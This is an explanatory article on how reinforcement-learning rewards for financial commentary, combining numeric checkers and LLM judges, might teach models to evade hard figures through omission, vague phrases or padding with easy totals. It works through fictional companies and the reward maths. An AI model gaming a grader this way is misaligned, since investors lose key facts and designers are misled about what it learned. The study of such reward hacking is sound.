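# Whether models trained on checked financial figures learn to write vaguely

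## How models are trained to write financial reports

A financial commentary explains how much a company sold and earned in a period, how that compares with a year earlier, and why it changed. Companies and analysts write these commentaries, and language models now draft them too. Some developers train a model for this work with a two-part reward, in which a program checks the figures and a second language model grades the prose. Because wrong figures lose points, the model might learn to state fewer figures and instead write smooth, general sentences that still earn a good grade.

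The facts in a commentary come mostly from filings, the official reports a company makes to a regulator. Most US public companies send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a pending proposal to let them report half-yearly instead of quarterly. A 10-K contains audited financial statements with notes, and a section called management's discussion and analysis, in which the managers give their own account of the year. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that most of the figures follow a common set of accounting rules (GAAP), but companies may add their own measures if they show how each one differs from the nearest standard figure. US law forbids companies from making materially false statements or leaving out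 material facts whose absence would make the rest misleading.

An analyst's report covers more than the filing. According to *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, a professional report on a company's shares typically has an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation with the argument for it, financial analysis with projections, and a risk assessment.

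### Why fluent models get figures wrong

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. After "revenue rose by", dozens of percentages would read equally well but only one matches the filing, so the fluency of the sentence doesn't show whether the figure is correct.

Models can pick the wrong number even when given the right page. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, for single figures from recent 10-K and 10-Q filings. The models answered 79.2% of questions correctly when the figure came from the current period in the main statements, 46.0% when it was for a business segment, and 41.4% when it appeared in running prose. Many wrong answers included a genuine quotation from the filing. Of 944 such answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from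 another period or column of the correct line. One model found the right line in a Bank of America filing but reported −2,874 instead of 3,145. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, has much the same categories of numeric error, plus one for applying the wrong formula to correct inputs.

Training on financial text can make a model invent more figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, on about 1,000 examples of professional financial writing. The tuned model got better at pulling out key points and risk factors, but an automatic quality score for its summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5, mainly because it had begun to invent revenue, cash flow and growth figures. That score is based on only ten summaries. In a larger test of 240 inputs, the share of summaries that Li and Liu's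 detector flagged for an invented currency amount rose from 5.4% to 82.5%.

The detector raised some false alarms, since it also flagged the original model for correctly copying dollar amounts from real filings. The cleanest comparison uses the 120 inputs that contained no absolute amounts, because any dollar figure in those summaries must be invented. The original model included a dollar figure in 0.8% of these summaries and the tuned model in 96.7%. In one input, Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, with no amount given. The original model repeated the 142%, while the tuned model wrote that the company had revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%. The tuned model had apparently learned to supply what a financial summary usually contains, since the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its outputs, whatever the source was about. Further training on finance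 questions and calculation exercises raised the share of flagged summaries to 90.8%.

In the same study, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 examples of the financial writing instead of 1,000, and the share of flagged summaries fell to 64.6%. They attribute the drop at least partly to a defect. On the synthetic inputs, this copy repeated a single sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything. This bears on vagueness because an error rate can fall when a model says less, even if the model is no more accurate.

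### Learning from a score

Li and Liu trained their models to imitate example texts, which contained nothing to show when a writer should withhold a number. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own reports instead. A grader gives each report a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of reports that score higher. Li and Liu propose reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, with penalties for unsupported figures and credit for withholding numbers, but warn that heavy optimisation against a reward can cause other failures.

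The usual method in the projects described here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, often eight or more. The grader scores them all. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out:

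advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four reports on the same quarter receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token of the first report more likely and every token of the last one less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for moving too far from a fixed copy of the model keep training stable.

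GRPO compares each report's score with the scores of the others in its group, so it can reinforce a vague report if the others score worse. If three reports attempt a difficult figure and get it wrong while the fourth says "solid growth", the fourth may score highest, depending on how the grader treats a missing figure. GRPO then applies the same advantage to the whole report, reinforcing the sentence that avoided the number along with everything else.

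The method also requires rewards to vary within each group, because if every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the fund manager Vanguard, calculate that a pass-or-fail reward would waste 43% of groups in this way if each group had eight answers and each answer had a 10% chance of success. This is a strong practical reason to give partial credit.

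### Rubrics, judges and hybrid graders

Partial credit usually comes from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, called an LLM judge, reads the answer and scores how well it meets each criterion. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward by dividing the points the judge awards by the points available. If a rubric gives 5 points for explaining why revenue changed, 3 for discussing risks and 2 for clear structure, a report that earns 5, 1.5 and 2 has a reward of 0.85. The judge in this paper also sees a source passage that the policy never sees.

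*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, trains models to write financial research reports using a GRPO reward. The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to a rubric and 0.4 to a judge's view of coherence, grounding and the research process. Each rubric criterion is marked by a judge from 0, if the report does not address it, to 4, if the report grounds it fully in evidence. Training with this reward raised the benchmark score by only 0.4 percentage points. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents to write reports, gives half the weight in its reward to the rubric and divides the rest among format, citations and use of search.

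*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) reports that GRPO training on financial advice raised a model's score from 8.457 to 9.514 on its judge's scale, putting it above several leading commercial models. The same judge supplied the training reward, so the scores need to be interpreted with caution. The paper treats the result partly as a measure of successful optimisation.

An LLM judge can assess an argument, but a program is better at checking figures. A hybrid grader's reward is a weighted mix of a numeric check, which extracts the figures from the text and compares them with filing data, and a rubric score from an LLM judge. Bansal and colleagues use a similar mix of a computed score and an expert rubric to train a model that rewrites search queries.

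The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2026), from the Qianfan Team at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gives the clearest example for financial commentary. A rule-based verifier extracts the numbers from a generated commentary and compares them strictly with true values taken from the source report. Higher accuracy earns a higher reward. A language model then looks for unsupported claims, checks that the expected topics are covered, and scores the style. The paper does not specify whether "accuracy" means the share of stated figures that are correct or the share of all the figures the commentary should have contained. Under the first reading, the verifier would not penalize a missing figure. In the scoring guide for *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, by contrast, even a missing value in a secondary line can cut the numerical mark from 50 points to 20.

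### Three ways to avoid a figure

A policy trained with a hybrid grader might learn to exploit what both the numeric check and the judge miss. The check can only compare figures it finds, and the judge may reward prose that sounds well informed. The policy could therefore leave figures out, make them vague with a range, a hedge or a word such as "strong", or fill the commentary with figures that are easy to verify and avoid the difficult ones. No published experiment has measured any of these behaviours in a policy trained on a hybrid financial grader, so most of the evidence comes from models trained for factual accuracy on other kinds of writing.

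A fictional manufacturer, Northmere Tools, illustrates the behaviours. It has just filed its third-quarter results. A competent commentary should contain five figures, all of which a writer can work out from the filing. The last column gives the policy's chance of getting each figure right if it tries.

| Required figure | Correct value | What the policy has to do | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
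| Revenue | $412.6 million | Copy a line from the income statement | 0.98 |
| Operating margin | 14.2% | Divide operating profit by revenue | 0.95 |
| Yearly growth | 8.3% | Compare with the same quarter last year | 0.90 |
| Organic growth | 3.1% | Remove the effects of acquisitions and currency movements | 0.65 |
| Net debt to adjusted earnings | 2.4 times | Combine debt, cash and the company's own earnings measure | 0.50 |

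A precise commentary might read:

> Revenue for the third quarter was $412.6 million, 8.3% above the same quarter last year, and the operating margin was 14.2%. Acquisitions and exchange rates accounted for more than half of the growth; organic growth was 3.1%. Net debt stood at 2.4 times adjusted earnings.

And a vague one:

> Northmere delivered a good third quarter. Revenue was $412.6 million, 8.3% above the same quarter last year, and the operating margin reached 14.2%. Organic growth was solid, with healthy demand in the main product lines, and the company kept a disciplined approach to its balance sheet.

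Every figure in the second version is correct. It keeps the three easy figures, describes organic growth only vaguely, and replaces the debt ratio with a remark about discipline. It is also more pleasant to read. But an investor who read only this version would not learn that most of Northmere's growth came from acquisitions, or how much debt the company carries, which are probably the two most important facts about the quarter.

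### Evasion and justified imprecision

Justified imprecision means leaving out a number, or giving a looser one, when the evidence does not support an exact figure. The original model in Li and Liu's Nvidia example did this when it repeated the 142% and gave no dollar amount. Nandula also tested ten models for it, using questions that the supplied pages did not answer, and the models correctly answered "not found" between 77.6% and 100% of the time. Xiao and colleagues build it into their system with a review step in which they instruct the model to soften or attribute any claim it cannot tie to a source.

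In the other case, evasion by vagueness, the model could have given the figure correctly but omits it or states it vaguely because that scores better. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage. It would have been evasion if a model had read the Nvidia passage and written only that data-centre revenue "grew strongly" because its training had rewarded such phrases.

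The wording alone doesn't show whether a vague phrase is justified or evasive. "Organic growth was solid" is justified if the filing gives no way to strip out the acquisitions. Northmere's filing does give a way, and the policy gets the calculation right about two times in three, so the phrase looks much more like evasion. The debt ratio is harder to classify. It can be calculated exactly from the filing, but the policy would get it wrong half the time, and a confident wrong ratio could do more harm than none. A careful analyst in that position would give net debt and adjusted earnings separately, or state the ratio and mark it as unchecked, because either would help the reader more than a sentence about discipline.

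## How figures are checked, and why some are easier to verify

The vague Northmere commentary's score depends on how the numeric check works. The check has to find the figures in a text, convert them to common units and periods, match each one to a fact in the filing, apply an error tolerance, recalculate figures that the filing does not state, check any citations, and combine the results into one number. Several common design choices in these steps let a vague statement pass more easily than a precise one.

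A second fictional company, Calder Foods, shows where this happens. Its annual filing reports revenue of $4.83 billion (up 6.4% on the year before), online sales growth of 12.7%, and operating cash flow of $610 million. A commentary puts revenue at "about $5 billion" and its growth at "5% to 8%", mentions "double-digit growth" online, and leaves out cash flow. The table shows how each of these fares under a simple check that searches the text for numerals and has no list of the figures a good report should contain.

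| Step | "about $5 billion" | "5% to 8%" | "double-digit growth" | Cash flow left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures | 5, with the word "billion" | 5 and 8, as separate figures | Nothing to extract | Nothing to extract |
| Convert units and periods | 5,000,000,000, without the "about" | 5% and 8% for the year | Skipped | Skipped |
| Match to the filing | Revenue of $4.83 billion | Growth of 6.4% | Skipped | Skipped |
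| Apply a tolerance | 3.5% too high: passes at 5%, fails at 1% | 22% too low and 25% too high: both fail | Skipped | Skipped |
| Recalculate | Not needed | 6.4% again, from two years' revenue | Skipped | Skipped |
| Check the citation | Passes if the cited page exists | Passes if the cited page exists | Passes if the cited page exists | Nothing to check |
| Combine | One right or one wrong figure | Two wrong figures | No effect | No effect |

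A range counts as two errors, one for each endpoint, even when the true value lies inside it, unless the designers add a scoring rule for ranges. A phrase like "double-digit growth" tells the reader less but incurs no penalty. Training on this check could therefore teach a model to replace ranges, as well as exact figures, with vague phrases.

### Extracting and converting figures

The simplest extractor searches for digits, so it also picks up page numbers, years and "Item 7". *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the numbers in machine-written reports on brain scans and clinical trials after filtering out common section, table and week numbers. Even so, of 483 warnings from the clinical-trial reports that were reviewed by hand, 32 came from misread text.

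*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step. For every number behind an answer, the model records a word-for-word quotation from the evidence, along with the period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis. An ordinary program then discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number. This removes invented quotations, but a genuine quotation with the wrong period attached can still get through. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

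A language model could recognise "double-digit growth" as a claim about size, but a search for digits would miss it. Designers who used one would have to decide how much credit to give the phrase compared with "12.7%".

Conversion matters because the same revenue can appear as $4.83 billion, as 4,830 million, or as 4,830,000 in a table headed "in thousands". Nandula found that wrong answers with genuine quotations attached most often had the wrong scale or unit. Guan and colleagues' program rejects an answer in plain dollars when the question requires billions, and it also compares periods. In one failure they collected, an agent (a model that looks up data with tools before it answers) compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

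A model can lose marks even for how it formats a figure. The rule-based verifier in Baidu's *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* enforces conventions such as writing "pct" instead of "%" for yearly changes. Writing "12.7%" breaks that rule, but a model can avoid the risk by writing "double-digit growth" instead.

### Matching a figure to the filing

US companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements, in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Each tag identifies the accounting item, the company, the period and the unit. A program can therefore look up Calder's revenue for the year and check the commentary against it, as Guan and colleagues do where tagged data exist.

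Other checkers only test whether a number is on an approved list. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for company filings that works this way. Ordinary code computes the figures and stores them as notes, a language model writes an answer from the notes, and a validator rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in the notes. Fan and colleagues accept a number if it matches any value in the statistical results or in short lists of derived values and conventional constants.

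The longer the list, the more often a wrong number will match something by accident. The "5" in Calder's "5% to 8%" would count as supported if the filing mentioned a 5% interest rate on a loan. A statement can also be false even when its numbers are genuine. Guan and colleagues cite the NumTrace benchmark, in which most failing claims have the right value but the wrong company, item, period, unit or scope. Fan and colleagues found a drug-study report that reversed the direction of the result while repeating numbers from the evidence. FActScore, an automatic measure of factual accuracy, gave the report a perfect score.

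The list can also be wrong. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it returned figures from a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker, under NVIDIA's name. Every number matched the notes, so the validator passed the answer at the first attempt. They then ran a controlled test on 60 questions, altering one figure in the passage the model would read. Checking the answer against the altered passage caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking it against the original caught 77%. A numeric check used in training should therefore take its true values from the filing itself, whatever extract the policy was given.

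### How much error to allow

A check's tolerance determines how much a writer can round. Fan and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the true value. Rajpurohit and colleagues accepted an answer within 1%, or within 0.1 in absolute terms, when they tested models on calculations. Baidu's *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* says its verifier compares values "strictly" but does not say whether that allows any rounding.

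A tolerance that is too loose or too strict can encourage vagueness. With a 5% tolerance, a model could round Northmere's growth from 8.3% to 8% and its debt ratio from 2.4 to 2.5 times without penalty. With no tolerance, "$413 million" would be marked wrong for revenue of $412.6 million, and a model that tends to round would score better by leaving the figure out.

Answers are also harder to check when the reference answer is itself imprecise. One reference in FinanceBench, a set of questions on company filings, reads "approximately $20 billion". The dataset marks a candidate answer of 20.0 as wrong, but Guan and colleagues found nothing in the filed facts or in a recalculation to contradict it, so their program accepted it. To avoid this problem, *Fin-RATE* forbids rounding when a model writes the reference answers for questions that track a company over several years. Its instructions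 for judging other models' answers, however, allow equivalent numbers and reasonable paraphrase.

### Recalculating derived figures

Some of the figures a reader most needs do not appear in the filing, and the program has to work them out. Guan and colleagues write the check as three conditions that must all hold:

- each input *x* equals its value in the filing
- the expected value *e* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the correct formula
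- |*e* − *v*| ≤ *t*, where *v* is the figure in the text and *t* is the tolerance

If Northmere's operating profit is $58.6 million and its revenue is $412.6 million, its operating margin should be 14.2%. If a commentary gives the margin as 15.2%, the three figures cannot all be correct. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true, identifies the figures that conflict.

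The arithmetic is easy to check, but the formula has to come from somewhere other than the policy, such as the company's filed list of which items add up to which totals, a register of standard definitions, or the question itself. Guan and colleagues' program skips this check if no definition applies and abstains if it cannot confirm an input.

The correct figure can depend on the definition used. When an agent was asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, it divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The expected answer was 17.5%, calculated using the combined revenue of the reportable segments. The agent had retrieved both revenue totals.

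Of the 190 wrong answers that Guan and colleagues examined, 145 came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 from a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two from faulty arithmetic, a wrong sign or a broken accounting identity. A language model assigned these categories without human validation, so the exact split is uncertain, but a checker that only redid the policy's calculations would probably catch very few errors.

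Fan and colleagues check derived values against a whitelist containing only the calculated quantities that their own reporting program uses. They left out arbitrary ratios between pairs of numbers because almost any figure can be produced by dividing one value by another. As a result, the check also flags correct ratios that are not on the list.

Such a check can be blunt. When Fan and colleagues inspected 483 warnings by hand, only 67 concerned an invented statistical result. The rest were misread text or harmless mismatches, such as a genuine number that was outside the extract the program checked against. The most reliable of the three systems they inspected produced 181 warnings and no inventions, while another produced 89 warnings, 20 of them for inventions. A reward based on the raw number of warnings would have favoured the less reliable system, as well as any policy that wrote fewer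 numbers. Fan and colleagues describe their measure as a conservative check on what a report adds, and did not design it as a training reward.

### What a citation check confirms

Citation checks vary as much as numeric ones. The validator built by Rajpurohit and colleagues confirms that a cited note or passage exists. In two of their live tests, it passed answers that cited a passage for a sentence the passage did not contain. The content came from elsewhere in the sample file, so the claims had some basis, but a reader following the citation would not have found that content there.

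Guan and colleagues go further and test whether each number appears in the supporting passage, and whether the document was already public on the date the question assumes. Both kinds of check are of little use for testing "double-digit growth", because a citation to the right page passes the first and the phrase contains no number to test in the second. A grader would need a language model to read the passage and decide whether the phrase follows from it, as it does in Calder's case.

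### Turning the checks into a reward

Suppose one Northmere commentary states all five required figures and gets four right, while another states only the three easy ones and gets them all right. Dividing the number of correct figures by the number stated gives factual precision, which is 0.8 for the first commentary and 1.0 for the second. Dividing the same counts by the five required figures gives coverage, which reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

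Baidu's system has most of the parts needed for either calculation. According to the *QianfanHuijin Technical Report*, the team first extracts a set of true values from the source report. After the policy writes its commentary, a rule-based verifier extracts the numbers, compares them with the set and gives a higher reward for greater accuracy. A language model then compares the analytical claims with the source, sorts the paragraphs by theme to check whether the expected themes are present, and scores the tone.

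Under these rules, Calder's "about $5 billion" and both ends of the range would probably count as wrong. "Double-digit growth" would not go through the numeric comparison, and it would pass the language model's check because the source supports it. A paragraph on sales growth could meet the requirement for that theme without containing any figures.

The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* does not specify the denominator, which determines how the missing cash flow affects the score. Baidu's team extracts the true values in advance, so it could penalize omissions, but someone would first have to select the values that matter, because a company report contains far more than a short commentary can use. The report also gives no weights for combining the two verifiers and no separate results for commentary. Its published scores cover areas such as professional exam questions, calculation and recognizing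 customers' intentions, so readers cannot tell whether the trained model's commentaries contain fewer figures than before.

The validator in Rajpurohit and colleagues' system has a clearer gap. It requires every number in the draft to appear in the notes, so a draft with no numbers passes that test. If a draft fails twice, the system substitutes a template filled in from the notes, which at least restores the figures, but a draft without numbers never triggers the substitution. The NVIDIA answer showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. It left out the margins the question asked about, and the validator had no rule against that. Rajpurohit and colleagues list coverage among the things the validator does not check.

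*Fin-RATE* penalises omissions, but less than errors. Its LLM judges compare each answer with a list of key points. They mark an answer "partial" if it lacks important points but contains no errors, and "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer. When the developers combine the judges' verdicts, a correct answer scores 5, a partial one 3 and an incorrect one 1, so an omission loses half as many points as an error. The judges must not penalise information merely because it is absent from the reference answer, since without the full filing they cannot tell whether an added fact is true. This rule covers only what a model adds and does not excuse omissions. The scores are for comparing finished models, and nobody has reported using them as a training reward.

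Guan and colleagues use a stricter method. For complex questions, a language model first lists the facts that the question requires. Omitting one counts as a violation and leads to rejection. If a claim is present but the evidence cannot settle it, the result is abstention.

They tested the program on 357 multi-step answers, of which 190 were wrong, and measured what share of the accepted answers were correct. With no checking, it was 46.8%. An LLM judge raised it to 56.4%, and the program raised it to 76.7%. The judge accepted 120 wrong answers and the program accepted 21. But the program also abstained on 67 answers and rejected 65 correct ones, while the judge rejected only 12 correct ones. These counts imply that the program accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, while the judge accepted 155. The comparison also favours the program because it could read the underlying filing tables,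 which the judge could not, and because its rules came from studying the same 190 errors.

A cautious checker suits a human reviewer, who can look into the doubtful cases. As a training reward, it would discourage working through complicated questions, because a policy that did so correctly would get credit less than half the time. Its designers would also have to decide how to score the checker's abstentions. If an unverifiable claim were penalized less than a rejected one, the policy could earn more reward by making claims that nobody can check.

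### Why totals pass more easily

Headline totals are safer for the model to state because it gets them right more often and the checker is more likely to confirm them when they are right.

Nandula tested figures from real filings and found much lower accuracy for business segments than for the main statements, which is some evidence for the first reason. Calculation adds to the difficulty. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave 100 financial calculations to Mistral-7B, a small model. It got 75% of earnings-per-share questions and 23% of net margins right, but no gross margins and no quarterly or yearly growth rates. GPT-5 answered 49 of the first 50 correctly, so this is a weakness of small models rather than of language models in general. It still matters here because financial firms often, for confidentiality, prefer small models they can run themselves.

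In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) found a similar pattern with loan agreements, which require borrowers to keep certain financial ratios within limits. They asked models whether a borrower complied, how much more debt it could take on, and how far its earnings could fall before it broke the agreement. An untrained model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 86.6% of the compliance questions, 60.4% of the debt questions and 34.1% of the earnings questions. Part of the gap comes from the form of the questions, since the compliance question has only three possible answers and the other two require a number. The gap also depends on the model, as a newer one with 27 billion parameters scored between 84% and 90% on all three.

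When Hall and Eiers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to translate each agreement into a formula and left the calculation to a solver, accuracy on the earnings question rose to 95.0%. Leaving out a ratio may be justified imprecision if a model cannot calculate it unaided, but it looks more like evasion if the model has a tool that can.

The second reason is that the checker seems much more likely to credit a correct subtotal than a correct piece of analysis. Guan and colleagues also tried their program on 600 subtotals from company accounts, where the filed data almost always include a rule for adding up the components. Their figures imply that it rejected 17 of the roughly 500 correct answers on which it reached a decision. On the multi-step questions, it rejected 65 of 134. The two sets differ in more than the type of figure, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

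Adjusted figures are probably even harder to verify. Each company defines its own adjusted earnings, so a register of standard formulas may have no entry for Northmere's debt ratio. The tags in a filing mainly cover the standard statements and their notes. Organic growth rates have the same problem, because the company decides which acquisitions and currency effects to remove.

A figure earns credit only if it is right and the checker confirms it, so the two probabilities multiply. Northmere's revenue has a 0.98 chance of being right if the policy states it, and with a checker that confirms 97% of correct totals, it would earn credit about 95% of the time. The debt ratio has a 0.50 chance of being right, and with a checker that confirms only half of the correct ratios, it would earn credit about 25% of the time. Because the policy receives only the final score, it can't tell a wrong ratio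 from a right one that the checker failed to confirm, and it learns to avoid the ratio in both cases.

If the check divides the number of correct figures by the number stated, GRPO would tend to reinforce commentaries that keep to revenue, profit and total assets. Padding would also raise the score. A commentary with four correct figures out of five scores 0.8, and adding five totals copied correctly from the accounts raises that to 0.9 without explaining the company any better. Dividing by the number of figures on a fixed list of required ones removes that gain.

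One of Baidu's efficiency measures might make the drift harder to reverse. The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* describes moving training examples that the model consistently gets right into a mastery pool, which training draws on only occasionally. This makes sense when a high score means the model has learned the task. But if the score ignored omissions, a model that stated only the easy figures would appear to have mastered the filing, and training would rarely return to it.

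### A policy that learned to cite famous papers

The closest thing to an experimental test of this drift comes from medicine. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford University, trained a small open model to give references that exist. The model had no search tool and had to recall them from memory. A program looked up each reference in two databases of academic publications, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and accepted it if the title, authors, year and journal matched closely enough. The reward for an answer was:

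reward = (valid references − 2 × invalid references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. One with eight references, two of them valid, would score (2 − 12) ÷ 8 = −1.25 if every sentence had a citation.

Goyal trained the model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that the program could not confirm fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7, and the total number of confirmed references across the 160 answers rose from 168 to 287.

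However, the references themselves changed. Before training, 54% of them included a DOI, a code that identifies a particular publication, and afterwards only 14% did. The checking program created an incentive to drop DOIs, because more exact references were easier to prove wrong. A reference failed if its DOI belonged to a different paper, but if it had no DOI, the program searched by title and author and accepted an approximate match.

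A model that replaces "organic growth was 3.1%" with "organic growth was solid" would be responding to the same pressure, but dropping a DOI is easier to defend. Many of the original DOIs were false, and a reader is better off with no DOI than with one that leads to the wrong paper. Goyal presents the change as a sign that the model had learned to cite more carefully. Dropping DOIs would be evasion only if the model also dropped ones it could have given correctly, and the project did not measure that.

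The model also moved towards well-known sources, with mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rising from 68 to 89. Such papers are easier to recall and often a good choice, and on a question about cancer the model learned to cite the landmark trials. It did worse on a question about how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model had cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward depended only on whether a paper existed, so a real but irrelevant reference scored as well as a useful one. But the model's score fell the most on this question, so citing famous papers did not help it there. The model seems instead to have carried over a habit from other questions to one where it didn't fit.

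Goyal argues from a six-part audit that the overall gain was genuine. The trained model did not recycle a few safe references across questions, repeat references within an answer more often than before, mismatch citation markers and the reference list, or crowd many citations into one sentence. The other two tests concerned the scores. Before training, the few answers with a positive reward earned it by citing little, averaging 2.5 references. After training, answers with a positive reward averaged 7.5, close to the average for all answers. Most of the improvement came from the worst answers, as the share of answers in which every reference failed fell from 39% to 28%.

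The audit is good evidence that the model had not found a crude trick. The test of positive answers is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 160 answers had a positive reward before training and only four after. None of the six tests measures whether the references were relevant or specific, so the audit could not have detected the drift in the cannabidiol answer. In a separate count, hedging expressions such as "may" and "suggests" hardly changed in the main model and rose slightly in a smaller one.

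Goyal's result is evidence against the prediction that models will always leave out whatever they are likely to get wrong. Goyal set the score for an answer without references at −1 to discourage leaving them out. But the average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so the model would have scored higher by citing nothing. It kept citing, probably because it rarely or never wrote an answer without references, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces. In a financial model, GRPO could more easily reinforce vague writing, since phrases such as "solid growth" are common in the commentaries it learned from.

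The evidence is also thin because it comes from one student's project, with a single training run for each set-up and one set of 40 test questions. Performance peaked halfway through training and then slipped slightly. A much larger model with no special training did better than the trained one, with 68.5% of its references unconfirmed. The task also differs from financial commentary, where a model given the filing can copy a figure instead of recalling it. Copying should make headline totals very safe to state, but it helps less with figures the model has to calculate.

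## When leaving out a figure earns more than stating it

A policy earns more reward by omitting a figure if it is likely enough to get the figure wrong and the check penalizes an error more than an omission. In the Northmere example, the policy's chances of being right were 0.98 for revenue, 0.95 for operating margin, 0.90 for yearly growth, 0.65 for organic growth and 0.50 for the debt ratio. The calculations below assume that the checker confirms every correct figure. If it fails to confirm some, omission becomes the better choice at a higher chance of being right.

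### Dividing by the number of figures stated

Suppose the numeric check rewards factual precision. A commentary with all five figures has an expected score of 3.98 ÷ 5 = 0.796. One with only the three safest has an expected score of 2.83 ÷ 3 = 0.943. The policy gains 0.147 by leaving out organic growth and the debt ratio.

This reward gives the policy no reason to stop at three figures, because stating revenue alone would score 0.98. The score for a commentary with no figures is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the designers have to choose a value. If they choose 1 because the text contains no errors, leaving out every figure is the safest option.

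Adding one to the denominator removes that problem. If *F* is the number of correct figures and *T* the number stated, the reward becomes *F* ÷ (*T* + 1). An empty commentary now scores 0, and a single correct figure scores only 0.5. Stating one more figure, with chance *p* of being right, changes the expected reward to (*F* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 2). That is an improvement only if

*p* > *F* ÷ (*T* + 1)

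so a new figure must have a better chance of being right than the commentary's current score.

| Figures stated, safest first | Expected precision | Expected *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| and operating margin | 0.965 | 0.643 |
| and yearly growth | 0.943 | 0.708 |
| and organic growth | 0.870 | 0.696 |
| and debt ratio | 0.796 | 0.663 |

The policy now scores highest when it states three figures. It leaves out organic growth, which has a 0.65 chance of being right, just short of the 0.708 needed to make it worth including. If the policy pads its answer with five totals from the accounts, each with a 0.98 chance of being right, its score rises to 0.859, and organic growth would need an even higher chance of being right to be worth including.

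The incentive to leave out a figure also depends on how capable the policy is. If it learned to get organic growth right 71% of the time, stating the figure would score higher than omitting it. A policy that got all five figures right 98% of the time would gain nothing by dropping any of them under plain precision, and would score lower for doing so under the smoothed version. Strong models are probably close to that level on standard ratios, judging by GPT-5's result in Rajpurohit and colleagues' test, while small ones are much further away.

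### A fixed penalty for each wrong figure

Another design gives +1 for a correct figure, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Stating a figure then has an expected value of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

With no penalty, every figure is worth stating. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.50, so the policy should state organic growth, while stating the debt ratio would only break even. A penalty of 2 raises the threshold to 0.67 and rules out both. At a penalty of 9, stating yearly growth only breaks even, and at 20 only revenue is worth stating.

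Under this rule, the threshold for stating one figure does not depend on the others, so padding no longer reduces the incentive to state hard figures. Padding still raises the score, since each copied total adds almost a full point.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule in different units. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores 0. The paper points out that the rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that cannot distinguish simple debt calculations from difficult ones may learn to avoid all debt ratios, including those it would have got right.

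Choosing *L* means deciding how much harm a wrong figure does. At *L* = 2, one error cancels two correct figures, and a policy that omits organic growth is behaving as its designers specified. But the rule gives zero both for saying nothing and for writing "organic growth was solid". It also gives zero for the careful analyst's solution of reporting net debt and adjusted earnings separately without the ratio, unless the check credits those two inputs. The rule therefore doesn't reward the policy for choosing the most useful of these options.

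### What the judge adds

In a hybrid grader, the judge's score can offset the gain from omission. If the numeric check uses plain precision and each part has half the weight, dropping the two hardest figures pays unless the judge's score falls by more than 0.147. If the judge has weight *w*, the required fall is

0.147 × (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*

which is 0.442 when the judge has a quarter of the weight and 0.049 when it has three-quarters.

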